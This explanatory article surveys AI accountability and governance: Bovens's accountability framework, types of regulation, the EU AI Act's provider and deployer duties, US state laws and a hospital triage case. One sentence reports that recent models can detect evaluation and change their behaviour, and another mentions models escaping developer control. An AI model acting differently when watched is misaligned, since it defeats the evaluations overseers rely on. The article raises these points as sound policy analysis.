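# AI accountability rules and whether they can verify that a system works

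## Accountability, governance frameworks and verification explained

An AI governance framework is a law, technical standard or voluntary code that sets duties for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written many of them, including the European Union's AI Act. The duties are similar across frameworks. An organisation has to decide who is responsible for a system, look for risks and reduce them, test the system, document it, monitor it after release and report what goes wrong. Lawyers, officials and committees outside the teams that design the systems write most of these duties, and inspectors check most of them by looking at documents and procedures. These checks can establish whether an organisation has complied, but it is much less clear how much can be learned from them about whether the system performs well or whether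 people should believe its answers.

### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution, and it lets an observer establish whether an official or organisation is accountable at all. Bovens had the public bodies of the European Union in mind, but the definition fits companies just as well.

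Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants on how likely they are to repay. The software company that sells the system is the developer, the bank that uses it in its own work is the deployer, and the banking supervisor is the forum. The bank first informs the supervisor by handing over its lending policy, the share of applicants it refused and the share of borrowers who defaulted. In the debate that follows, the supervisor asks why the system refuses so many people who recently moved to the country, and whether the bank ever looked at them separately. Finally, the supervisor passes judgement, and may approve the bank's conduct, order it to stop using the system, or fine it.

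For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely handing over information because consequences are possible, even if the bank is never fined. Transparency alone also falls short of accountability. If the bank publishes a description of its scoring method on its website, anyone can read it, but no particular body has the job of questioning the bank about it.

The supervisor may also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who should answer for it. The developer's engineers built the model, a credit bureau supplied data, a consultant picked the cut-off score and a loan officer issued the decision. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that AI products may make this problem worse, because developers often build on datasets and software of unknown origin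 and because some of the "hands" are machines. A bank that is willing to explain a refusal may be unable to do so if the developer keeps the method secret.

Bovens's conditions can distinguish between real accountability arrangements. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies them to several, including the software that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost rated accountability there as "strained" because trade secrecy blocks information about the best-known tool, and neither its developer nor the court system has to justify itself to a designated body when the tool errs. Rost gave a rating of "strong" to the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for medical devices that contain AI. The agency reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order a recall. Both the scale and the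 ratings are Rost's own, but the gap between the two cases is wide enough to remain despite some disagreement about the grades.

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes accountability as a chain in which documents, disclosures and access to systems support independent evaluations, which in turn feed into liability, regulation and market pressure. Without those evaluations, a supervisor has no good way of telling whether the documents are true.

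### Three kinds of rule

How a rule is written heavily affects what an inspector can find out. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of an organisation's work at which they intervene. Technology-based rules prescribe a technique, performance-based rules set a result to reach, and management-based rules require the organisation to plan by studying its own hazards, choosing its own remedies and, usually, keeping records of both. The following invented requirements show how each type could apply to the bank.

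| Kind of rule | Example | What an inspector can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | The bank may use only models whose every factor a loan officer can read | Whether the model is of that type | Whether such a model makes good lending decisions |
| Result | No more than 3% of new borrowers may default within a year | The default rate in the bank's accounts | Whether the bank met the target by turning away everyone doubtful |
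| Management process | The bank must identify risks, write a plan to control them, follow it and keep records | Whether the analysis, plan and records exist and, given enough expertise, whether they are any good | Whether the risks actually fell |

Technique rules work where firms operate in similar ways and change slowly, since the regulator can then find one method that suits them all. Result rules need a result that the regulator can measure at reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer argue for management-based rules where neither condition holds. They were writing about food, chemicals and pollution, but AI fits the description fairly well, because systems differ enormously, they change within months, and many of the harms that worry regulators are hard to measure before they occur. This helps explain why so many AI duties are management-based.

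The same features make these rules hard to enforce. In the late 1990s, US regulators began requiring food companies to identify the points in production where contamination could enter, set limits at each point, and record whether they kept to them. Coglianese and Lazer reviewed the early inspection data and found that the Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of these visits the line was not running, so the inspector could only review paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors permanently inside meat and poultry plants, but they could check only whether staff followed the company's safety plan and lacked the expertise to judge whether it was sound. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the company's hazard analysis was incomplete.

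Management-based rules exist because a company knows its own hazards better than the government does. For the same reason, the company knows which hazards an inspector would never find, and it gains little by writing them down, particularly if they are expensive to fix.

*Salmonella* in the sampled meat nevertheless dropped by roughly 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the new rules came in. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures compare contamination before and after the rules without controlling for anything else that changed in those years. The drop is still some evidence against the view that badly followed paperwork rules must be useless. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash (2005) concluded that strategies of this type can yield positive results, but not results large or dependable enough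 to make them the mainstay of environmental protection.

### What it means to regulate from outside

A rule applies from outside system design when the people who write and enforce it do not choose the system's training data, its model or the goal its developers optimise for. The rule binds an organisation, and someone inside has to turn it into engineering. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call a government in this position a "meta-regulator", which directs firms to regulate themselves and reserves the power to oversee how well they do it.

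To keep a bank from penalising poor neighbourhoods, engineers can change the design of its scoring system by deleting the postcode from the input data, so that the system cannot read it. A legislature can instead forbid discrimination by neighbourhood, in which case the bank has to work out whether its model is inferring the neighbourhood from other details, such as the shops where an applicant spends money. The legal rule covers more and will outlast any particular model. But it doesn't change the system until someone at the bank or the developer acts on it, and the supervisor relies mostly on the bank and the developer to report what they did.

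Better access narrows this gap but does not always close it. Rost notes that recent AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training logs does not show how it behaves outside evaluations.

### Four statements that are easy to confuse

Someone who hears that a system "passed its checks" might reasonably take this to mean any of the following.

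1. *The organisation followed its procedure.* The bank held the risk review that its policy requires. Minutes, logs and interviews can confirm this.
2. *The document is complete.* The technical file has an entry for every item on the required list. An inspector needs only the file and the list.
3. *The test score is true.* The developer reports that, given one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, the system scores the first higher 85 times out of 100. Anyone with the system and the test data can recompute the figure.
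4. *The system works in use.* It sorts this bank's applicants, this year, well enough to lend on. To find out, someone must follow the loans, and even then part of the evidence is missing, because nobody learns whether the people the bank refused would have repaid.

None of these guarantees the next. A review can take place and leave half the file empty. A complete file can contain a false test score, and even a correct score may come from testing on borrowers in another country during an economic boom. Conversely, a system may work very well at a bank that never wrote anything down. Much confusion about AI regulation comes from treating evidence that a review took place, or that the file is complete, as evidence that the system works.

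Verification, evaluation and audit are different ways of checking. Verification means checking from evidence whether a stated claim is true, such as by recomputing the developer's figure of 85 out of 100. Evaluation means measuring or judging how a system behaves, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. For example, an evaluator might submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the scores. An audit is an independent examination that verifies claims and judges a system or organisation against a standard, and it may use evaluations as evidence.

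Goodman distinguishes between whether a system lives up to the claims made about it and whether it meets baseline criteria for trustworthy AI. The choice of standard matters because a system whose developer truthfully advertises a mediocre score passes the first test but may well fail the second.

How much an auditor can do depends on what records the organisation has kept. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of a system, together with the processes around it, to undergo systematic and independent assessment. The paper distinguishes this from transparency, the availability of information about the system, and from explainability, whether people can understand how the system reaches its decisions. Both help an auditor, but an auditor with good logs, traceable data and proper documentation can make some progress even when nobody can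 explain a model's individual decisions. The paper adds that outsiders tend not to regard a company's internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### Performing well and being believable

"The system works" is also ambiguous because it can refer to technical performance or epistemic reliability. Technical performance is how well a system does a defined task, on a chosen measure, under stated conditions. Typical measures are accuracy, error rate and speed. Epistemic reliability is the extent to which a system's answers tend to be true and its expressed confidence matches how often it is right. The match between confidence and how often the system is right is called calibration.

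A loan-scoring system can rank applicants well and still state probabilities that people shouldn't believe. Suppose it orders applicants correctly from safest to riskiest, so a bank that wants to lend to the best thousand can use it to choose them. But it also gives a 2 per cent chance of default to a group of borrowers of whom 8 per cent go on to default. A bank that sets its interest rates by those probabilities will lose money. Conversely, a question-answering system that declines nine questions in ten and is almost always right about the tenth gives answers people can believe, but it performs badly as a tool for answering questions. A rule that demands "accuracy" without further detail could let either system through.

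### Settled standards and empty rituals

Lechterman's main argument is that accountability has a more limited job than its enthusiasts suppose, which is to verify compliance with principles people have already settled on. It cannot supply those principles. Officials who faithfully serve a murderous regime are, in one sense, thoroughly accountable. Lechterman gives the example of a credit-rating algorithm whose designers wanted to widen access to credit and curb capricious loan officers. It achieved both aims but treats certain people unfairly. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much weight intentions, actions and results should each carry, and reporting to a supervisor cannot settle that.

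The accountant Michael Power raised a different worry, that as auditing spreads, organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can readily examine. The audits then reassure everyone while the underlying work goes on as before. In the bank's case, people would hold the risk review meeting just to produce minutes. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, teaching, environmental and many other audits joined financial ones, and traces it to political demands for accountability.

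It is harder to establish how often this happens. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) returns to three weaknesses that critics had found in the book: it leaned on British experience, it tended to pick cases where the effect had already appeared, and it offered no mechanism to explain why auditing persists. The second weakness is serious for applying the argument to AI, because a collection of hollow audits cannot show what share of all audits are hollow. Power had by then worked out a mechanism, based on how keeping an audit trail shapes the people who keep it. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) also accepts that auditing does not inherently destroy value and may even add to it.

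The best reply to both worries, though a modest one, is that even a purely procedural check leaves a record of the evidence and of who was responsible. If the bank's file records who approved the scoring system, when, and based on which test, a supervisor investigating bad loans knows whom to question and can compare what that person believed with what happened. Without the file, the supervisor knows only that many people were involved. Lechterman grants that accounts help diagnose problems, refine standards and punish failures even while people disagree about the standards, and that some wrongs are obvious enough to condemn without a finished theory.

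But the reply assumes the records are accurate. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of the food rules who warned that companies had little reason not to falsify their logs, particularly without protection for employees who speak up. A signature gives a supervisor someone to question, but the supervisor also needs evidence not written by the bank to catch that person in a false answer.

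## Finding out which duties apply and who answers for the system

In the bank example, the supervisor already knew whom to question and under which rules. Usually the organisation's own lawyers work this out first, and regulators often see only their conclusion. The answer depends on where people use the system, what the organisation has done to it and what it is for. Mistakes here affect later inspections, because an organisation that wrongly decides it is only a deployer will never write the risk analysis or test reports that an inspector would want.

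### Jurisdiction

The EU's AI Act also applies to companies outside the EU. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the rules on who is covered in Article 2. They bind anyone who places a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. They also bind deployers in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. A credit bureau in Singapore that scores applicants for a Spanish bank therefore falls under the Act even if its software never leaves Singapore. The Act exempts military and national-security systems, systems built solely for scientific research, and people using AI in their private lives. It also exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to its transparency rules.

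The United States has no general federal AI statute, so a company has to check each state's laws. Colorado's law covers companies doing business in the state that make or use tools for important decisions about people. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only the developers of very large models. California also has rules on automated decisions under its privacy law, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside them because the privacy law covers only certain businesses.

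### Role

The AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider". The term also covers an organisation that has someone else develop a system and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The bank remains a deployer if it buys a finished product. But if it hires a contractor to build a scoring system and runs the result under its own name, it is both provider and deployer, and owes both sets of duties.

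Importers and distributors also have duties, mostly checking paperwork. An importer must verify that the provider has carried out the required assessment, drawn up the technical file and attached the CE marking, the symbol a provider uses to declare that a product complies with EU law. A distributor must check for the marking, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. Neither has to run the system, so both can meet their duties without anyone testing the product after it leaves the provider.

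The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* distinguishes developers from deployers in much the same way. However, a company that makes a component does not count as a developer if someone builds that component into a decision-making tool without the company's actual knowledge.

### Class of system or model

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases. The second level is high-risk systems, which carry most of the Act's duties. The third covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must disclose that they are machines. The fourth covers all other systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

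A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that product law already requires an independent body to assess, such as a medical device, lift or toy, or a safety component of such a product. Alternatively, its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and access to essential services. Scoring people's creditworthiness is on that list, so the bank's system is high-risk.

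A system with a use listed in Annex III can still avoid being classed as high-risk if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which would probably rule out the bank's. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to a national authority on request.

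An outsider can check how a system is classified because classification depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines by reference to the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. If the file describes a tool for sorting job applications by date but the brochure promises to find the best candidates, an inspector can compare the two to check whether the system is in the right class. The class doesn't depend on how well the system works, so the provider of a terrible film recommender has the same duties as the provider of an excellent one.

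General-purpose models have their own classification because they have no single intended purpose. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Systemic risk is a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely through the economy or society. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Training computation appeals to legislatures because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the model can do. It is therefore only a proxy for ability, and becomes a less accurate one as engineers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

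Colorado classifies tools by their role in a decision. Its law applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, loan, home, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. An inspector cannot establish that from the developer's brochure and has to examine how the deployer uses the tool. Loan officers, for example, may nearly always follow the score, or they may hardly look at it.

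### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU amended the Act before most of its high-risk duties had started. Cooley, a law firm, records that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, largely because the technical standards meant to support them were late. Steptoe, another firm, stresses that it did not suspend the duties already in force. The main dates are now:

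- **2 February 2025:** the first eight bans.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's power to fine their providers followed a year later.
- **2 August 2026:** most transparency duties.
- **2 December 2026:** the ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.
- **2 December 2027:** duties for high-risk systems with a listed use.
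- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk systems in regulated products.

If a system is already on the market when its date arrives, the high-risk duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The bank could therefore buy a scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years outside the high-risk rules, provided the design isn't significantly changed.

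#### Providers

Article 16 requires the provider of a high-risk system to meet the Act's technical requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must also keep the technical file for ten years, put the system through a conformity assessment (which it performs itself for most listed uses), sign a declaration of conformity, and correct or withdraw the system if it falls short. By signing the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance. The technical file must also contain test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

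Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for carrying out these duties. The last item the article lists, 17(1)(m), is an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for each of the twelve items before it, which include design control, testing, data management and incident reporting.

This idea is narrower than Bovens's because it assigns responsibility inside a company without making the company answer to anyone outside it. Article 21 adds an outside party by requiring providers to give a competent authority the documents and logs it needs to assess conformity. With both in place, an inspector who doubts a system's training data could look up who was in charge of data management and ask that person why the company left out applicants under 25. But even a complete chart of responsibilities can name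 people who make poor decisions or lack the authority to make any. To find that out, the inspector has to look at particular decisions, for example by checking whether the named manager ever delayed a release.

A small company may apply Article 17 in proportion to its size. A bank that builds its own system satisfies most of the article by following the internal governance rules of financial services law, but it still needs the arrangements the AI Act requires for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

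#### Deployers

Article 26 gives deployers fewer duties. They must use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and make sure that any input data they control suits the system's purpose. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

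Much of this depends on the provider's instructions, which must state how accurate the system is and when it may perform worse. A bank that follows misleading instructions exactly may comply fully with the rules and still make bad loans.

Article 27 also requires public bodies, private companies providing public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment describes how they will use the system, whom it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The 2026 amendments let deployers refer to a data protection assessment they have already done, which saves work but makes it easier to reuse an assessment written to answer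 a different question. Because Article 27 requires a description of risks but no test results, the authority can see from the assessment that the bank considered recent immigrants, for example, but not how the system treats them.

#### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 stops organisations from taking on a provider's power without its duties. A deployer, importer or distributor becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

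1. puts its own name or trademark on the system;
2. substantially modifies it, and it remains high-risk; or
3. changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a company whose customer ignored its warnings, but it also gives providers a reason to add such a prohibition to their terms of use. The new provider must then prove without this help that the system works.

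#### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI supervision, and to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers of openly released models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

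Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The articles are short and general, and the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the summer's amendments.

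### Frameworks that organisations choose to follow

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023, after consulting with companies and researchers. The framework divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (set policies and decide who is responsible), *map* (describe the system's purpose, setting and possible harms), *measure* (test and track the risks identified by mapping) and *manage* (decide which risks to act on, and act on them). It states that executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk, and that developers should demonstrate a system's validity and document where the evidence stops applying. In asking for this evidence, it addresses whether a system works more directly than several of the binding laws do.

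The NIST framework is voluntary, and NIST does not inspect companies that say they follow it. A company can announce that its practices "align with" the framework with only a spreadsheet as evidence. The framework gains legal weight when a statute refers to it. Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a defence to companies that followed it, but the legislature removed that defence when it replaced the law. Texas still offers one to companies that substantially comply with NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI. The framework's text can also change for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so a company that cites the framework should say which version it means.

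ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is for organisations that want a certificate. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning how an organisation sets a policy, assigns roles, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state which it applies and justify leaving out the rest. An outside body can then certify the organisation for a scope the organisation has chosen. The bank might get its certificate for the department that runs the customer chatbot, and a reader of its website could wrongly assume that the certificate covers loan scoring. Even a certificate that covers loan scoring concerns how the bank manages AI and does not include an error rate for the scores.

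### The United States

#### California and New York

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

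Under SB 53, "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, help with making a weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law does not cover unfair loan decisions, however many there are. Within its subject, SB 53 makes some checks possible that a voluntary promise would not. Anyone can compare a company's published framework with its report on a new model. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. But each company writes its own framework, so it can make the framework easy to follow by promising little.

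New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it to follow California's approach closely, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois may have gone further. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) describes an Illinois statute that requires independent audits every year, but it is weak evidence because it mistakes the RAISE Act for a law about chatbots.

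#### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending court challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

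The new statute mainly requires disclosure. Developers must tell deployers what the tool is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, its known limitations and how to monitor it. Deployers must tell consumers that they use the tool. If a decision goes against a consumer, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. The consumer can then ask for correction of wrong data and for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, be able to overturn the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply default to the tool's output. Deployers must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

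In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, Colorado has dropped a management-based rule and put almost no performance requirements in its place. No provision requires the bank to measure its system's error rate. But people who are refused know their own circumstances and can notice that the explanation is wrong, which gives the state a source of information outside the company that a risk programme's paperwork would not. Those people cannot sue under this law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 must usually give the company 60 days to fix the problem first. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for 2026–27, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

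The rules that will clarify Colorado's law are still being drafted. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives a filing date of 11 August 2026 for the first draft, and an interim draft followed on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the Attorney General's department has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them or binding itself to the promise. The Chamber wants a grace period of at least a year and has an obvious interest in getting it, but the complaint also matters for consumers, because someone whose bank carelessly ignores the law cannot tell whether anybody will act.

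#### The federal government

A June 2026 executive order set up what it calls a voluntary framework for developers to give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

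The argument depends on whether a developer can realistically refuse. After the withdrawal, any company planning a release knows that the government can take its product off the market under a different law, and that seems enough to make the request more than an invitation. The arrangement still differs from normal licensing, in which an authority publishes its criteria, decides on an application and gives reasons that the applicant can challenge. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials may well be asking developers hard questions, but outsiders can't tell what standard the officials apply, or whether a model got through because it performed well in a test.

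### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users about generative and "high-impact" AI, and to manage the risks of high-impact systems. High-impact systems are those used in areas such as health care, hiring and lending. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act and has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

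China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and are responsible for the content their services produce, including its political acceptability. Services that could shape public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. The state therefore examines outputs much more directly than in Europe or the United States, but it tests whether a model's answers are permitted, which doesn't establish that they are accurate.

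### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Legal force | Whom it binds | Main duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers | Manage risk, test, document and oversee the system | Often the provider itself, then national authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law since August 2025 | Model providers | Document the model; with systemic risk, also evaluate it and reduce the risks | AI Office |
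| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance | Signatories | Keep the code's commitments | AI Office |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | Govern, map, measure and manage risks | Nobody by default |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Organisations that adopt it | Run an AI management system | Certification bodies, for those wanting a certificate |
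| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Developers of very large models | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Law from January 2027, barring a court delay | Developers and deployers of decision tools | Inform deployers and consumers; offer human review | Attorney general |
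| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary on paper | Developers of the most capable models | Give the government early access | Federal agencies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Law since January 2026 | Companies offering AI in Korea | Notify users; manage high-impact risks | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China's generative AI measures | Law since August 2023 | Providers of public services | Control training data and content | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries |

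### A worked example: hospital triage

Suppose a public hospital in Lyon wants help deciding which emergency patients to see first. It licenses a general-purpose language model from an American developer. A local contractor trains the model further on the hospital's old intake notes and connects it to the nurses' screens. The model reads each new note and suggests one of five urgency levels. The hospital gives the system a name and starts using it.

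The AI Act applies because the hospital is in the EU and the developer supplies its model there. The hospital had the system developed and put it into service under its own name, so it is both the provider and the deployer. Under Article 25, it would also be both if it had repurposed a finished office assistant for triage. If the contractor had sold the system to hospitals under its own brand, the contractor would be the provider and the hospital would have only a deployer's duties, even though the software could be identical in all three cases.

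Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so the system is high-risk from 2 December 2027. If it is also a medical device, it could be high-risk by the product route too, which has a later date. On a plain reading, a system on both routes must meet the earlier date, though the amended Act lets it use the conformity procedure of medical device law. If the hospital starts using the system in 2026 and counts as a public authority, it has until August 2030 to comply. A private clinic that starts using the same system in 2026 need not comply until someone significantly changes the design.

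Once the duties apply, they fall as follows:

- **The model developer** must describe the model's general capabilities and limits to those who build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it for that. Nothing obliges the developer to test it on emergency patients.
- **The contractor** must agree in writing with the hospital what information, access and help it will supply. So must the developer, as the supplier of a model inside a high-risk system.
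- **The hospital as provider** must analyse the risks, check that the old notes suit the purpose, test the system, declare its accuracy and sign for its conformity.
- **The hospital as deployer** must train nurses to oversee the system and give them the authority to overrule it. It must also monitor results, tell patients about the system and assess its effect on their rights.
- **The nurse** owes nothing directly under the Act. Her duties come from her employer and her profession.

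The further training is unlikely to make the hospital responsible for the model itself. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model counts as its new provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original, which is far more than a hospital could afford.

Suppose that after six months a doctor notices that the system ranks older women with heart attacks as less urgent than men with similar symptoms. The original model may have learned this from medical writing that describes heart attacks mainly in men. The nurses who wrote the old notes may have made the same mistake, the contractor may have set the boundary between levels badly, or the nurses on duty may have stopped questioning the suggestions. This is the problem of many hands, and the Act deals with it by making one organisation answerable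 for the finished system. The authority goes to the hospital, which then has to pursue its suppliers. The hospital can reread its own notes, re-run the contractor's work and test the original model from outside, but it cannot inspect the training text unless the developer agrees. The authority may therefore never learn what went wrong, even though it quickly learns that the hospital is responsible.

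In Colorado, by contrast, if a decision tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, a court must allocate fault between the developer and the deployer according to what each did. The law also voids contract terms that shift the cost of one party's own wrongdoing onto the other, so each company has a reason to take care of its own part. But a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. The maker of a general-purpose model who never offered it for triage would therefore probably owe nothing if a deployer used it that way.

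Little of the Colorado law applies to a hospital in Denver beyond that liability rule. The statute exempts health-care providers covered by federal health privacy law from its duties on documentation, explanation and human review, except when they make employment decisions or, in part, when they decide who qualifies for financial help. It also exempts medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration. The hospital must give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, which it can include in other notices. If the model is large enough, under California's law its developer will have published a safety framework about weapons and loss of control. Whether any AI or device regulator examines the triage suggestions themselves depends mainly on whether the Food and Drug Administration treats the system as a medical device.

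## Turning a legal duty into a technical requirement

The hospital in Lyon will have to declare how accurate its triage system is, but the AI Act sets no minimum accuracy. Article 15(1) requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. Robustness here means the system keeps working despite errors, faults or inconsistent inputs.

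An engineer cannot build to that sentence without knowing which mistakes to count, on which patients, and how many are too many. The Act does not answer these questions itself. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks (shared tests) and methods of measurement, and Article 15(3) requires the provider to state its accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 40 leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal.

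### How a standard acquires legal force

The Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, and delegates from national standards bodies draft them in a joint committee on AI. In the text, "shall" creates a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, so the choice between them can decide whether a provider has to run a test. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act that they support. After the national bodies comment and vote, the Commission reviews the text. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission cites a standard only if the text accurately reflects the law.

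Citation creates a presumption of conformity. If a provider follows the standard, authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that it falls short. The provider may prove compliance another way, but following the standard is usually easier.

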